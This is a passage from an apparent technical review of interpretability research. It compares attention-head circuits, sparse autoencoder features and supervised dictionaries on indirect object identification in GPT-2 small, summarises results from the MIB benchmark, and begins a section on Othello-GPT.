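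Grammar accounted for 2.9 percent of the groups they classified but 15.3 percent of the prompts those groups explained. They suggest, but did not test, that training may dedicate a few neurons to frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as grammatical agreement. If they are right, subject-verb agreement, the standard benchmark for comparing features with neurons, is a task on which neurons are unusually likely to do well.

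## Features against attention heads

The neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement did not include the attention layers, which were left running. Wang and colleagues instead included only attention heads in their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and left the MLP layers intact. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on the same model could therefore ask what features add to this detailed explanation in terms of heads.

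### The head circuit for indirect object identification

A reader expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to end with "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

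Three steps solve the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only on chosen later parts of the model. They took the replacement activations from sentences in which three different names each appear once. The table below describes their seven classes of heads. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for subject.

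| Class | Active at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Copy the name one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Send the same signal by another route |
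| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Varies by head | Take over if the name movers are missing |

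The evidence is clearest for the three name movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check whether they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues gave them the residual stream at a name and looked at which tokens their output promoted. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

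The name movers attend more to Mary than to John because of two signals from the S-inhibition heads. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect, and Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate token and induction heads. They didn't determine whether it encodes a place in the sentence, the distance between the two Johns or something else.

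With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 87 percent of it. That percentage is a simple ratio of the two logit differences and does not correct for the score of an empty circuit, as later work does.

The circuit did worse on completeness. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. The results were close when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by as much as 3.09. Redundancy makes this incompleteness hard to fix. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over.

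The head-level account made a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the clauses raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but few circuits have passed even this kind of test.

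### What a count of heads leaves out

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the 26 in the circuit are 18 percent of them. Wang and colleagues count each head at each token position as a separate node, which makes the same circuit 1.1 percent of the model. The abstract of their conference version gives 28 heads instead of 26. They also tested a circuit without the backup and negative name movers, which has 13 heads by the counts in their text. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, but removing random heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

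These counts leave out the MLP layers, even though the head circuit depends on them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task.

Comparing the number of heads with the number of features has the same problem as counting error terms, because a single head produces many numbers. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position, so 26 heads, each at one position, produce 1,664 numbers in total, more than a circuit of several hundred features does. But a task may use only one or two of a head's 64 dimensions.

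Circuits are better compared by how much of each node remains unexplained. The label "induction head" describes where a head attends, and path patching shows that later heads depend on its output, but neither reveals what the output contains. In the head circuit for this task, the position signal is a very important vector that nobody had interpreted. Several hundred features could leave less unexplained than 26 heads if their labels are accurate and the error terms contribute little to the circuit's output. If either condition fails, the larger circuit may explain no more than the smaller one.

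### Splitting a head's output into features

To find out what heads write, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, before the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them. Each feature direction $d_i$ then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of head $k$ is

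$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}.$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, those two heads get shares of 57 and 43 percent. One head can write many features, and several heads can write one feature together, so no fixed number of features corresponds to one head.

The dictionaries were sparse, with about 20 features or fewer active at a time. The researchers inspected 30 features per layer and judged 80 percent interpretable on average. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction preserved 76 to 99 percent of the improvement in the model's predictions that the layer's actual output gives over an output of zero.

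Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the highest share for each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of heads have several roles. The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. They tested this without the autoencoder and found that removing the head harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer. The 90 percent figure is less certain because it relies on human judgement of only ten features per head.

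Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text, but it also links the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, turned out to do something more general, which is to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single role and the head isn't polysemantic, though they aren't fully convinced.

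Polysemantic heads are a problem when a head's label has to hold on all text, but less of a problem when a circuit covers only one task. A head that completes web addresses elsewhere may do only one thing in sentences about John and Mary. To be useful in such a circuit, features have to reveal something about the head's output on the task itself.

### The position signal

To study the position signal, Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction heads, with its features plus the error term. They then set each feature to zero in turn and recorded the change in logit difference. Three features stood out, all of which respond to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal indicates which side of "and" the name first appeared on, and has little to do with its numerical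 position.

The researchers tested this idea without the autoencoder. They took the attention outputs at the second "John" in layers 5 and 6 and replaced them with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences used different names and extra text, which changed the repeated name's absolute positions and the distance between its two occurrences but kept it on the same side of "and". Replacing the outputs with those from this set preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. Using outputs from sentences that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent.

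The word "and" clearly matters, but 43 percent is a large remainder if the signal depends only on that word. Part of the remainder may come from the baseline, because realistic activations could do less damage than zeros even if they carry the wrong signal.

This is good evidence that features can show what information a head passes on. A supervised dictionary with a label for the order of the names would probably have found the same signal, but the label wouldn't have pointed to "and". The autoencoder suggested the hypothesis, but the tests didn't use the autoencoder, so the result doesn't depend on its accuracy.

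Features also helped Kissane and colleagues distinguish two heads that had seemed redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 (the first number is the layer) are both induction heads, meaning that after "A B ... A" they attend to B and promote it as the next token. The features of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had repeated. In a test on random tokens, head 5.1's attention to the predicted token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeated stretch grew longer, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 for short stretches. When the researchers shortened the match in ordinary text to one token, head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Here the features improved the description of the heads, and the head remained the unit of explanation.

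### The same heads with different features

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced features through the whole model. They decomposed the attention outputs with autoencoders and replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the layer's input-output behaviour. If the attention weights stay fixed, each active feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so they could compute each contribution exactly for the replacement model. However, the transcoders only approximate the original MLP layers.

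The resulting circuit passed through many of the same heads. The features that move the answer to the end of the sentence came from heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the three name movers. The S-inhibition heads matched less closely. Ge and colleagues list 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, while Wang and colleagues list 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

Ge and colleagues swapped the first two names in the sentence and found that the same heads handle both orders but use different features. The head-level account treats the two orders alike, since the answer is "Mary" whether the sentence begins "When John and Mary" or "When Mary and John".

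When Mary comes second, her name activates a feature for a person or thing that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature for "and", because "and" followed the first "John". At the final "to", another feature combines this information and directs attention to the name after "and", and the name movers copy "Mary" from there. When Mary comes first, her name activates a feature for someone likely to be the main topic. The second "John" now matches a "John" that came after "and", so attention from the final "to" goes to the main topic instead.

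Both circuits use the same features for the words "John", "and" and "Mary", for the word after "John", and for words that usually come before a person or object. Ge and colleagues list these shared features themselves, so they go too far in calling the two sets completely different. The circuits differ in how they mark "Mary" and how they locate that name from the final token.

The account also rests on one pair of sentences, and Ge and colleagues describe their interpretation as non-rigorous. Kissane and colleagues' experiments support the part about "and", but not the claim that the model looks for a main topic when Mary comes first. If that claim is correct, the head circuit's single algorithm covers two ways of finding the answer, and averaging over both name orders would hide this.

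### How a head determines where to attend

Output features describe what a head copied, but not why it attended to the position it copied from. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain this step. This is a large omission for indirect object identification, because attending to Mary instead of John is the hard part and copying the name is easy.

A head determines its attention by comparing vectors. It computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by 8 in GPT-2 small. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features with directions $v_p$, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

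$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{p,q} f_p(x_i)\, f_q(x_j)\, (W_Q v_p)\cdot(W_K v_q),$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. A pair contributes when one feature is active at the current position, the other is active at the attended position, and the head's weights connect them.

Ge and colleagues used this decomposition on a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice. At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the earlier "M". The largest contributions came from pairs that matched a "Web" feature at the current position with a "previous token was Web" feature at "M". The method makes the head's matching rule readable, at least for this sentence.

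In Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found cases where the tokens alone are misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The main feature pair matched Ivory Coast with Zambia, because an earlier head had written Zambia features at the position of "a". When the researchers tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so the choice of country matters, but Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case.

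A list of feature pairs can still fail to reveal the rule a head follows. For the head that links the two tokens of a year, the pairs matched "1" with the three digits after it, as expected. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With 100 features active at each of two positions, one attention score has 10,000 terms. Many of them may not matter, because a term that raises every position's score equally doesn't change the softmax output.

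Query-key transcoders are meant to reduce the number of feature pairs behind each attention score. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a version for GPT-2 in which one dictionary supplies features for queries and another for keys, and both are trained to reproduce the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer. Each feature has a separate direction for every head, so several heads can use the same feature. Between 10 and 20 features are active per token, which leaves roughly 100 to 400 pairs per score. The aim is to combine these transcoders with others for the value and MLP computations, so that features replace every part of the model.

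Low-rank sparse attention, proposed in 2025, replaces the attention layer with a trained substitute that has far more heads. Each head copies information along a single direction, and only a few are active at any token. These heads are about as fine-grained as features, but each has its own attention pattern, so it can represent both what information moves and where it comes from.

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that removes all but about 0.4 percent of attention connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The remaining connections are easier to trace, but the resulting circuit belongs to the retrained model, and the original may have done the task differently.

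### The missing common score

Neither Kissane and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues scored both a feature circuit and the head circuit on indirect object identification with the same metric, so their results don't show which unit gives the more faithful circuit. Kissane and colleagues removed single features from one layer and kept the error term. Ge and colleagues removed all the error terms and added up contributions to the output on 20 sentences. The head circuit's 87 percent comes from mean ablation with every MLP layer intact.

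GPT-2 small's success rate on the task depends on the test. Wang and colleagues report 99.3 percent, counting an answer as correct if the right name scores higher than the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a feature-level study of the same model and task, reports 79.7 percent accuracy on its own prompts.

A fair comparison would use the same sentences and the same ablation for both circuits, treat the MLP layers the same way, and report the score with and without error terms. It would also recompute the attention weights after the ablation. Ge and colleagues' score keeps the weights from the full model, in which the name movers already attend to Mary, so it doesn't test whether their feature circuit can direct that attention itself, which is the hardest step of the task.

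## Comparison with supervised dictionaries on indirect object identification

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Indirect object identification is easier to check because the head circuit for the task already suggests what information the model needs, namely the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of the two comes first. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a dictionary from these three labels and used it as a ceiling for what an SAE could achieve. They concluded in that preprint that SAEs fell short of it. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) also tested newer SAE designs and found some that came close, but only among SAEs trained on the task's own sentences.

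### Building a dictionary from labels

At a given place in the model, such as the output of one attention head, Makelov and colleagues approximate the activation for a prompt $p$ as an average plus one feature for each label:

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{order}(p)}.$$

The feature for a particular value, such as "the indirect object is Mary", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

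$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \mathrm{IO}(p) = \mathrm{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big].$$

Here is an invented example with activations of only two numbers and no label for the subject.

| Indirect object | Its place in the sentence | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | First | (20, 12) |
| Mary | Second | (20, 4) |
| Anna | First | (4, 12) |
| Anna | Second | (4, 8) |

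The overall average is (12, 9). The two Mary prompts average (20, 8), so Mary's feature is (8, −1), and Anna's is (−8, 1). Similarly, the feature for "first" is (0, 3) and the one for "second" is (0, −3). For Mary in first place, the reconstruction is (12, 9) + (8, −1) + (0, 3) = (20, 11), while the true activation is (20, 12). The error arises because order matters more for Mary than for Anna, which a sum of separate features can't represent. To change Mary to Anna, we subtract Mary's feature from the true activation and add Anna's. This gives (4, 14), close to the true activation for Anna in first place, (4, 12).

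A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers. The prompts use 216 names, so each dictionary has over 400 features, but only three are active at once. Makelov and colleagues computed the dictionaries by averaging over 20,000 prompts, which works here because the names and their order vary independently. For correlated labels, they recommend fitting all the features together by least squares.

The features also revealed a detail absent from the head circuit. Makelov and colleagues split each name mover's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, and most pairs contributed almost nothing. But in head 10.0, the indirect object's name reduced attention to the indirect object, just as the subject's name reduced attention to the subject. This head therefore seems to distinguish the two names by order alone. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, do not reduce attention to the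 indirect object. They identify the answer one layer earlier and pass it to head 10.0.

### Whether the reconstruction is enough

Makelov and colleagues ran their tests on six groups of activations from Wang and colleagues' circuit, such as the outputs of the name movers or the values that the S-inhibition heads read. The tests therefore evaluate dictionaries at known locations in a circuit. They don't involve searching for a circuit, and they give no node counts to compare with those for subject-verb agreement.

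The supervised dictionaries were compared with two kinds of SAE. Task SAEs were trained only on indirect object sentences, and general-text SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

To test whether a reconstruction is sufficient, the researchers put it in place of the real activation and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one, which was about 3.3. To test whether it is necessary, they removed it and kept only the average activation and the error term:

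$$a \leftarrow \bar{a} + (a - \hat{a}).$$

If the dictionary has captured everything the task needs, the error term is useless and this does as much damage as mean ablation. The score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m_{\mathrm{error}} - m_{\mathrm{mean}}|}{|m_{\mathrm{full}} - m_{\mathrm{mean}}|},$$

where each $m$ is an average logit difference. Suppose the full model scores 3.3, mean ablation leaves 0.3, and keeping the error term leaves 0.9. Necessity is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, and the missing 0.2 reflects task information that the dictionary left in the error term.

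The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. The standard task SAEs did somewhat worse, but at most locations they recovered over 80 percent of the logit difference that mean ablation removes, using fewer than 25 active features. General-text SAEs did clearly worse than task SAEs.

Those general-text SAEs were not very good even on web text. Depending on the location, their reconstructions recovered only about 40 to 90 percent of the performance lost under mean ablation, and 20 to 90 percent of their features were almost never active. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

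Neither the sufficiency score nor the head circuit's 87 percent subtracts the logit difference that remains after mean ablation. If mean-ablating a group of heads left a logit difference of 1.65, a reconstruction with no information about the names would score 0.5.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A dictionary that separates the three attributes should let a researcher change one and leave the others alone. With supervised features this takes a single swap, as in the example of Mary and Anna. Makelov and colleagues tested each edit by comparing the model's prediction with the one it made when they patched in the activation from a real prompt with the new value. In the preprint, predictions after supervised edits to the indirect object and the order matched this second prediction more than 80 percent of the time. Edits to the subject's name were less informative, because the predictions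 often matched without any edit.

SAE features have no labels, so an algorithm had to choose which ones to swap. Let $a_s$ be the activation to edit and $a_t$ the activation from the target prompt, with active features $S$ and $T$. The algorithm looks for features $R$ to remove and $A$ to add that solve

$$\min_{\substack{R \subset S,\ A \subset T \\ |R \cup A| \le k}} \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i v_i - a_t \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

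where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the features' activations on the two prompts. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm picks features greedily. It can choose different features for every prompt, which means that an SAE loses nothing by organising names in an unexpected way.

A small number of swaps isn't enough to show that a dictionary separates the attributes. An SAE could have one feature for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of indirect object, subject and order. One swap would then perform any edit, but only by replacing the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each edit. They gave each feature a weight, its share of the reconstruction:

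$$w_i = \frac{f_i v_i \cdot (\hat{a} - b)}{\lVert \hat{a} - b \rVert_2^2}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so an edit that removes a total weight near 1 has thrown away almost everything.

The table combines results from the two versions. Top-k SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations, here three.

| Dictionary | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 (one out, one in) | Over 80 percent agreement for indirect object and order |
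| Task SAE, standard | 2 to 6 | Can change the order, but the indirect object only to a small extent |
| Task SAE, top-k | 2 | Competitive with the supervised dictionary |
| General-text SAE, standard | Often 32 or more | A noticeable effect, often at the cost of most of the activation |

Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on the task.

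The control was a set of task SAEs whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so training the directions helps. But in the preprint, the control did about as well as the general-text SAEs. The control had the advantage of training on the task's sentences, but this is still a poor result for general-text SAEs, which are supposed to work on any text.

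The more favourable conclusion in the conference version has a narrow basis. For this task, Makelov and colleagues trained the newer designs only on indirect object sentences, and they set the top-k SAEs to three active features to match the three labels. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know that number. The circuit comparisons on subject-verb agreement, by contrast, used general-purpose dictionaries.

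Two smaller experiments by Makelov and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. Swapping as few as two features of a standard task SAE produced the same answer as real patching 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent with no edit.

The other experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt mentions a child who loves an animal and a sport and ends "really loved both". After an activation from a prompt with a different animal was patched in, the model ranked the new animal highest among the six possible animals 77.1 percent of the time. A supervised edit achieved 73 percent and left the sport almost unaffected. Top-k SAEs trained on the stories in general did not match the supervised edit,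 even with eight features changed. The newer top-k design alone apparently does not make a general dictionary as good as a supervised one.

### Reading the features

To see whether SAE features correspond to the labels, Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that fit a description, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

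$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on 50 prompts, and Mary is the indirect object in 40 of those and in 60 prompts altogether. Its precision is then 0.80, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.73. Supervised features score 1 by construction.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring description of each SAE feature. The candidate descriptions were single names, names in a particular position, the gender associated with a name, and groups of up to 10 names (30 for general-text SAEs). Many features of both kinds of SAE scored above 0.8. In the general-text SAEs, between 25 and 1,176 features per location had a description that passed the threshold. But because there are so many groups of names to choose from, a high score is easier to reach with a group than with a single name.

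The descriptions mostly matched Wang and colleagues' account of each head. For example, features of the duplicate token heads indicated the repeated name, and features of the name movers' outputs indicated the indirect object. The descriptions were also somewhat useful for predicting the effects of interventions. With task SAEs, removing every feature that scored below 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, while removing those above 0.6 greatly reduced it. Edits that used only the best-described features were not much worse than edits that could use any feature.

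The general-text SAEs again needed many features for such edits. They had plenty of readable features, but changing a few of them did not control the model. A high F1 score shows when a feature is active, but a feature with a good description can still carry only a small part of the information that later heads use.

### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

Both failures that Makelov and colleagues studied most closely occur in the queries of head 10.0 at the final "to". These queries contain the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs learned features for indirect objects and hardly any for subjects, a failure Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. They varied the dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training length, and used up to 100,000 prompts, but even the best SAEs had a feature with an F1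 of at least 0.5 for only about 10 percent of subjects, compared with about 85 percent of indirect objects.

The likely cause is that the supervised dictionary's vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so an SAE reduces its reconstruction error more by learning indirect object features. To test this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's vector from the activations. As they removed more, the SAEs found more subject features.

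They also reproduced the effect in a toy model. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random vectors, one from a set of longer vectors and one from a set of shorter vectors, with average lengths copied from head 10.0. SAEs easily found a feature for each of the longer vectors but often missed the shorter ones. The effect faded when the researchers accepted features with lower F1 scores, which suggests that SAEs still represent the shorter vectors, but less cleanly. A variable can therefore affect the answer without having its own node in a feature circuit.

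Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two values, but SAEs often divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same order, and the sets had no clear meaning. SAEs trained from different random seeds or on different prompts split the order more similarly than chance would explain, so the splitting was not just noise from training.

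The toy model for over-splitting has two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Their centres are 4 units apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A person would want one feature per cloud. But a typical point lies about 10 units from the centre of its own cloud, so most of the reconstruction error comes from scatter inside the clouds, and extra features can reduce it. Makelov and colleagues compared the best two-feature SAE with one feature per cloud to an SAE with 1,000 suitably scaled random features. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every sparsity penalty they tried, up to the point where the two-feature SAE was almost never active. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so more training examples would not fix the problem.

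As they point out, splitting a feature isn't necessarily a mistake, since the binary attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. But splitting still adds nodes to a circuit, and in this case nobody can label them. Over-splitting and occlusion both result from a training objective that ignores how the model uses the information.

### An attempt to extend the method

The original method needs a known circuit and a separate SAE for each activation tested. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both requirements. They used attribution to find the connections between attention heads where changing one attribute had the largest effect, then computed supervised dictionaries for the heads at the start of those connections. To avoid training new SAEs, they reconstructed each head's output from features of a public residual stream SAE. They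 chose active features that pointed in a similar direction to the output and fitted their strengths by least squares.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency (corrected for mean ablation) and necessity, and over 90 percent of supervised edits succeeded. SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features did worse on all of these measures. Even 16 SAE edits to the subject name or to the order of the names had no significant effect on the model's prediction.

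Venhoff and colleagues then used a task in which the model must continue a repeated pattern of tokens, and added two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 and succeeded on over 80 percent of edits. In Gemma-2-2B, 16 edits with SAE features changed the predicted name correctly 40 to 50 percent of the time. Dictionary size mattered when they allowed only two edits. The SAE with about 65,000 features succeeded on 25 percent of examples, and the one with 16,000 on about 5 percent.

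These results, which come from SAEs that other teams had trained, support the earlier finding that general-text SAEs give poor control. But each head's output was reconstructed using least squares instead of the SAE's own feature strengths. Least squares can make a strength negative, for example, which the SAE never does. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from this workaround. The indirect object task was also easy for the supervised dictionaries, which had only ten names to represent.

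### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared units on more tasks and reached the harsher conclusion that SAE features are no better than "neurons". The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The conclusion comes from the variable track, which tests whether swapping part of a hidden vector between two inputs has the effect that a simple algorithm predicts.

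Adding 17 + 25 carries a 1 into the tens column, while adding 30 + 47 does not. If part of the model's vector represents whether a 1 is carried, replacing that part of the vector for 17 + 25 with the same part from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

The methods differ in which parts they can swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the predicted answers to learn new directions in the activation space. Another method learns a mask that selects the useful units from an existing set. Mueller and colleagues applied the mask to plain coordinates and to features from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

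| Variable and model | DAS directions | Selected coordinates | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours, Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
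| Carried 1 in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

SAE features had lower average scores than coordinates in all 16 comparisons that included both, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three of these comparisons, by one point each.

Mueller and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, use "neuron" to mean "a single dimension of any hidden vector". In every test that included SAE features, the "neurons" were residual stream coordinates, so the benchmark doesn't show how SAE features compare with MLP neurons.

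Such coordinates did well here, although Marks and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of them as SAE features for subject-verb agreement in the same Gemma model. A concept spread over hundreds of coordinates makes a circuit much larger, but the benchmark's score does not depend on how many units the mask selects, so the mask can select them all. The two results are compatible if SAE features represent a variable compactly but lose some of the information about it.

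Some of the gap could also come from the selection step, which involves choosing among many thousands of SAE features. SAE features trailed by 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice tasks, which have 110 and 2,251 training examples, but by only 1 to 4 points on the task about city facts, which has 100,000 (example counts from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

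Mueller and colleagues compare directions with whole heads on indirect object identification, but report no SAE results for this task. Using the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, they tried to separate the signal for the subject's position from the signal for its name, and measured the squared error in the predicted logit difference. The best assignment of whole heads had an error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS directions within the heads reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. This is direct evidence that parts of a head can be better units than the whole head, but finding them required labels.

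The circuit track measures the size of different units by counting connections. A whole component, such as a head, counts as all of its outgoing connections, and one coordinate of its output counts as a fraction $1/d$ of them, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. By this measure, circuits built from individual connections did much better than circuits built from whole components. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with simple attribution scores, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.03 for connections and 0.38 for components. Selecting a component includes all its connections, even those that aren't useful. The track's baselines did not include SAE features, and its size measure does not cover them.

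Arad and colleagues later invited other teams to improve on the benchmark's scores. The one team that entered the variable track made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections, so the DAS scores are not an upper limit.

### Whether the labels are the right ones

Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE could do badly on these tests because it has learned the model's real concepts and the human labels are wrong. They replied that their labels came from independent evidence about the circuit, and that the editing test allows an SAE to use any features. They also considered the labels a reasonable target because people will want to control models in terms they understand.

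Some evidence suggests that the tests can reject bad labels. When Makelov and colleagues labelled the first, second and third names in each sentence instead of the indirect object, the subject and their order, the reconstructions were poor. A dictionary that combined each name with its position gave nearly the same reconstructions as the original dictionary.

However, the tests cannot distinguish between labels that always coincide. All their sentence templates join the two names with "and", so "comes first" and "comes before 'and'" refer to the same name. Kissane and colleagues' experiments suggest that the word "and" matters to the model. A supervised dictionary could therefore pass every test with a description that would fail on other sentences.

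SAEs can also divide up names in ways the labels miss. Makelov and colleagues describe a general-text feature that is active when the indirect object's name starts with "E". On web text, it is active before other words that start with "E" and makes them more likely. It would score poorly as a feature for Emily or Ethan, but it appears to be a real part of how the head copies words.

Even DAS located the carried 1 only weakly in Llama 3.1 8B, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. A low score for SAE features on this task is therefore little evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

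However, this objection can't fully explain why the general-text SAEs did poorly on indirect object identification, because they also did poorly on the sufficiency and necessity tests, which evaluate SAEs without labels. Their reconstructions had lost part of the information GPT-2 small needs for the task, whatever concepts it uses.

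## Board-game models whose internal variables are known

On indirect object identification, a dictionary could score low because the researchers chose the wrong labels. This is less likely with board games, because a short program can work out the true board from a list of moves, and models trained only on such lists also track the board. A good dictionary for one of these models should therefore have features for what is on each square, and researchers can check whether it does.

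### How the models represent the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It receives only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02 percent.

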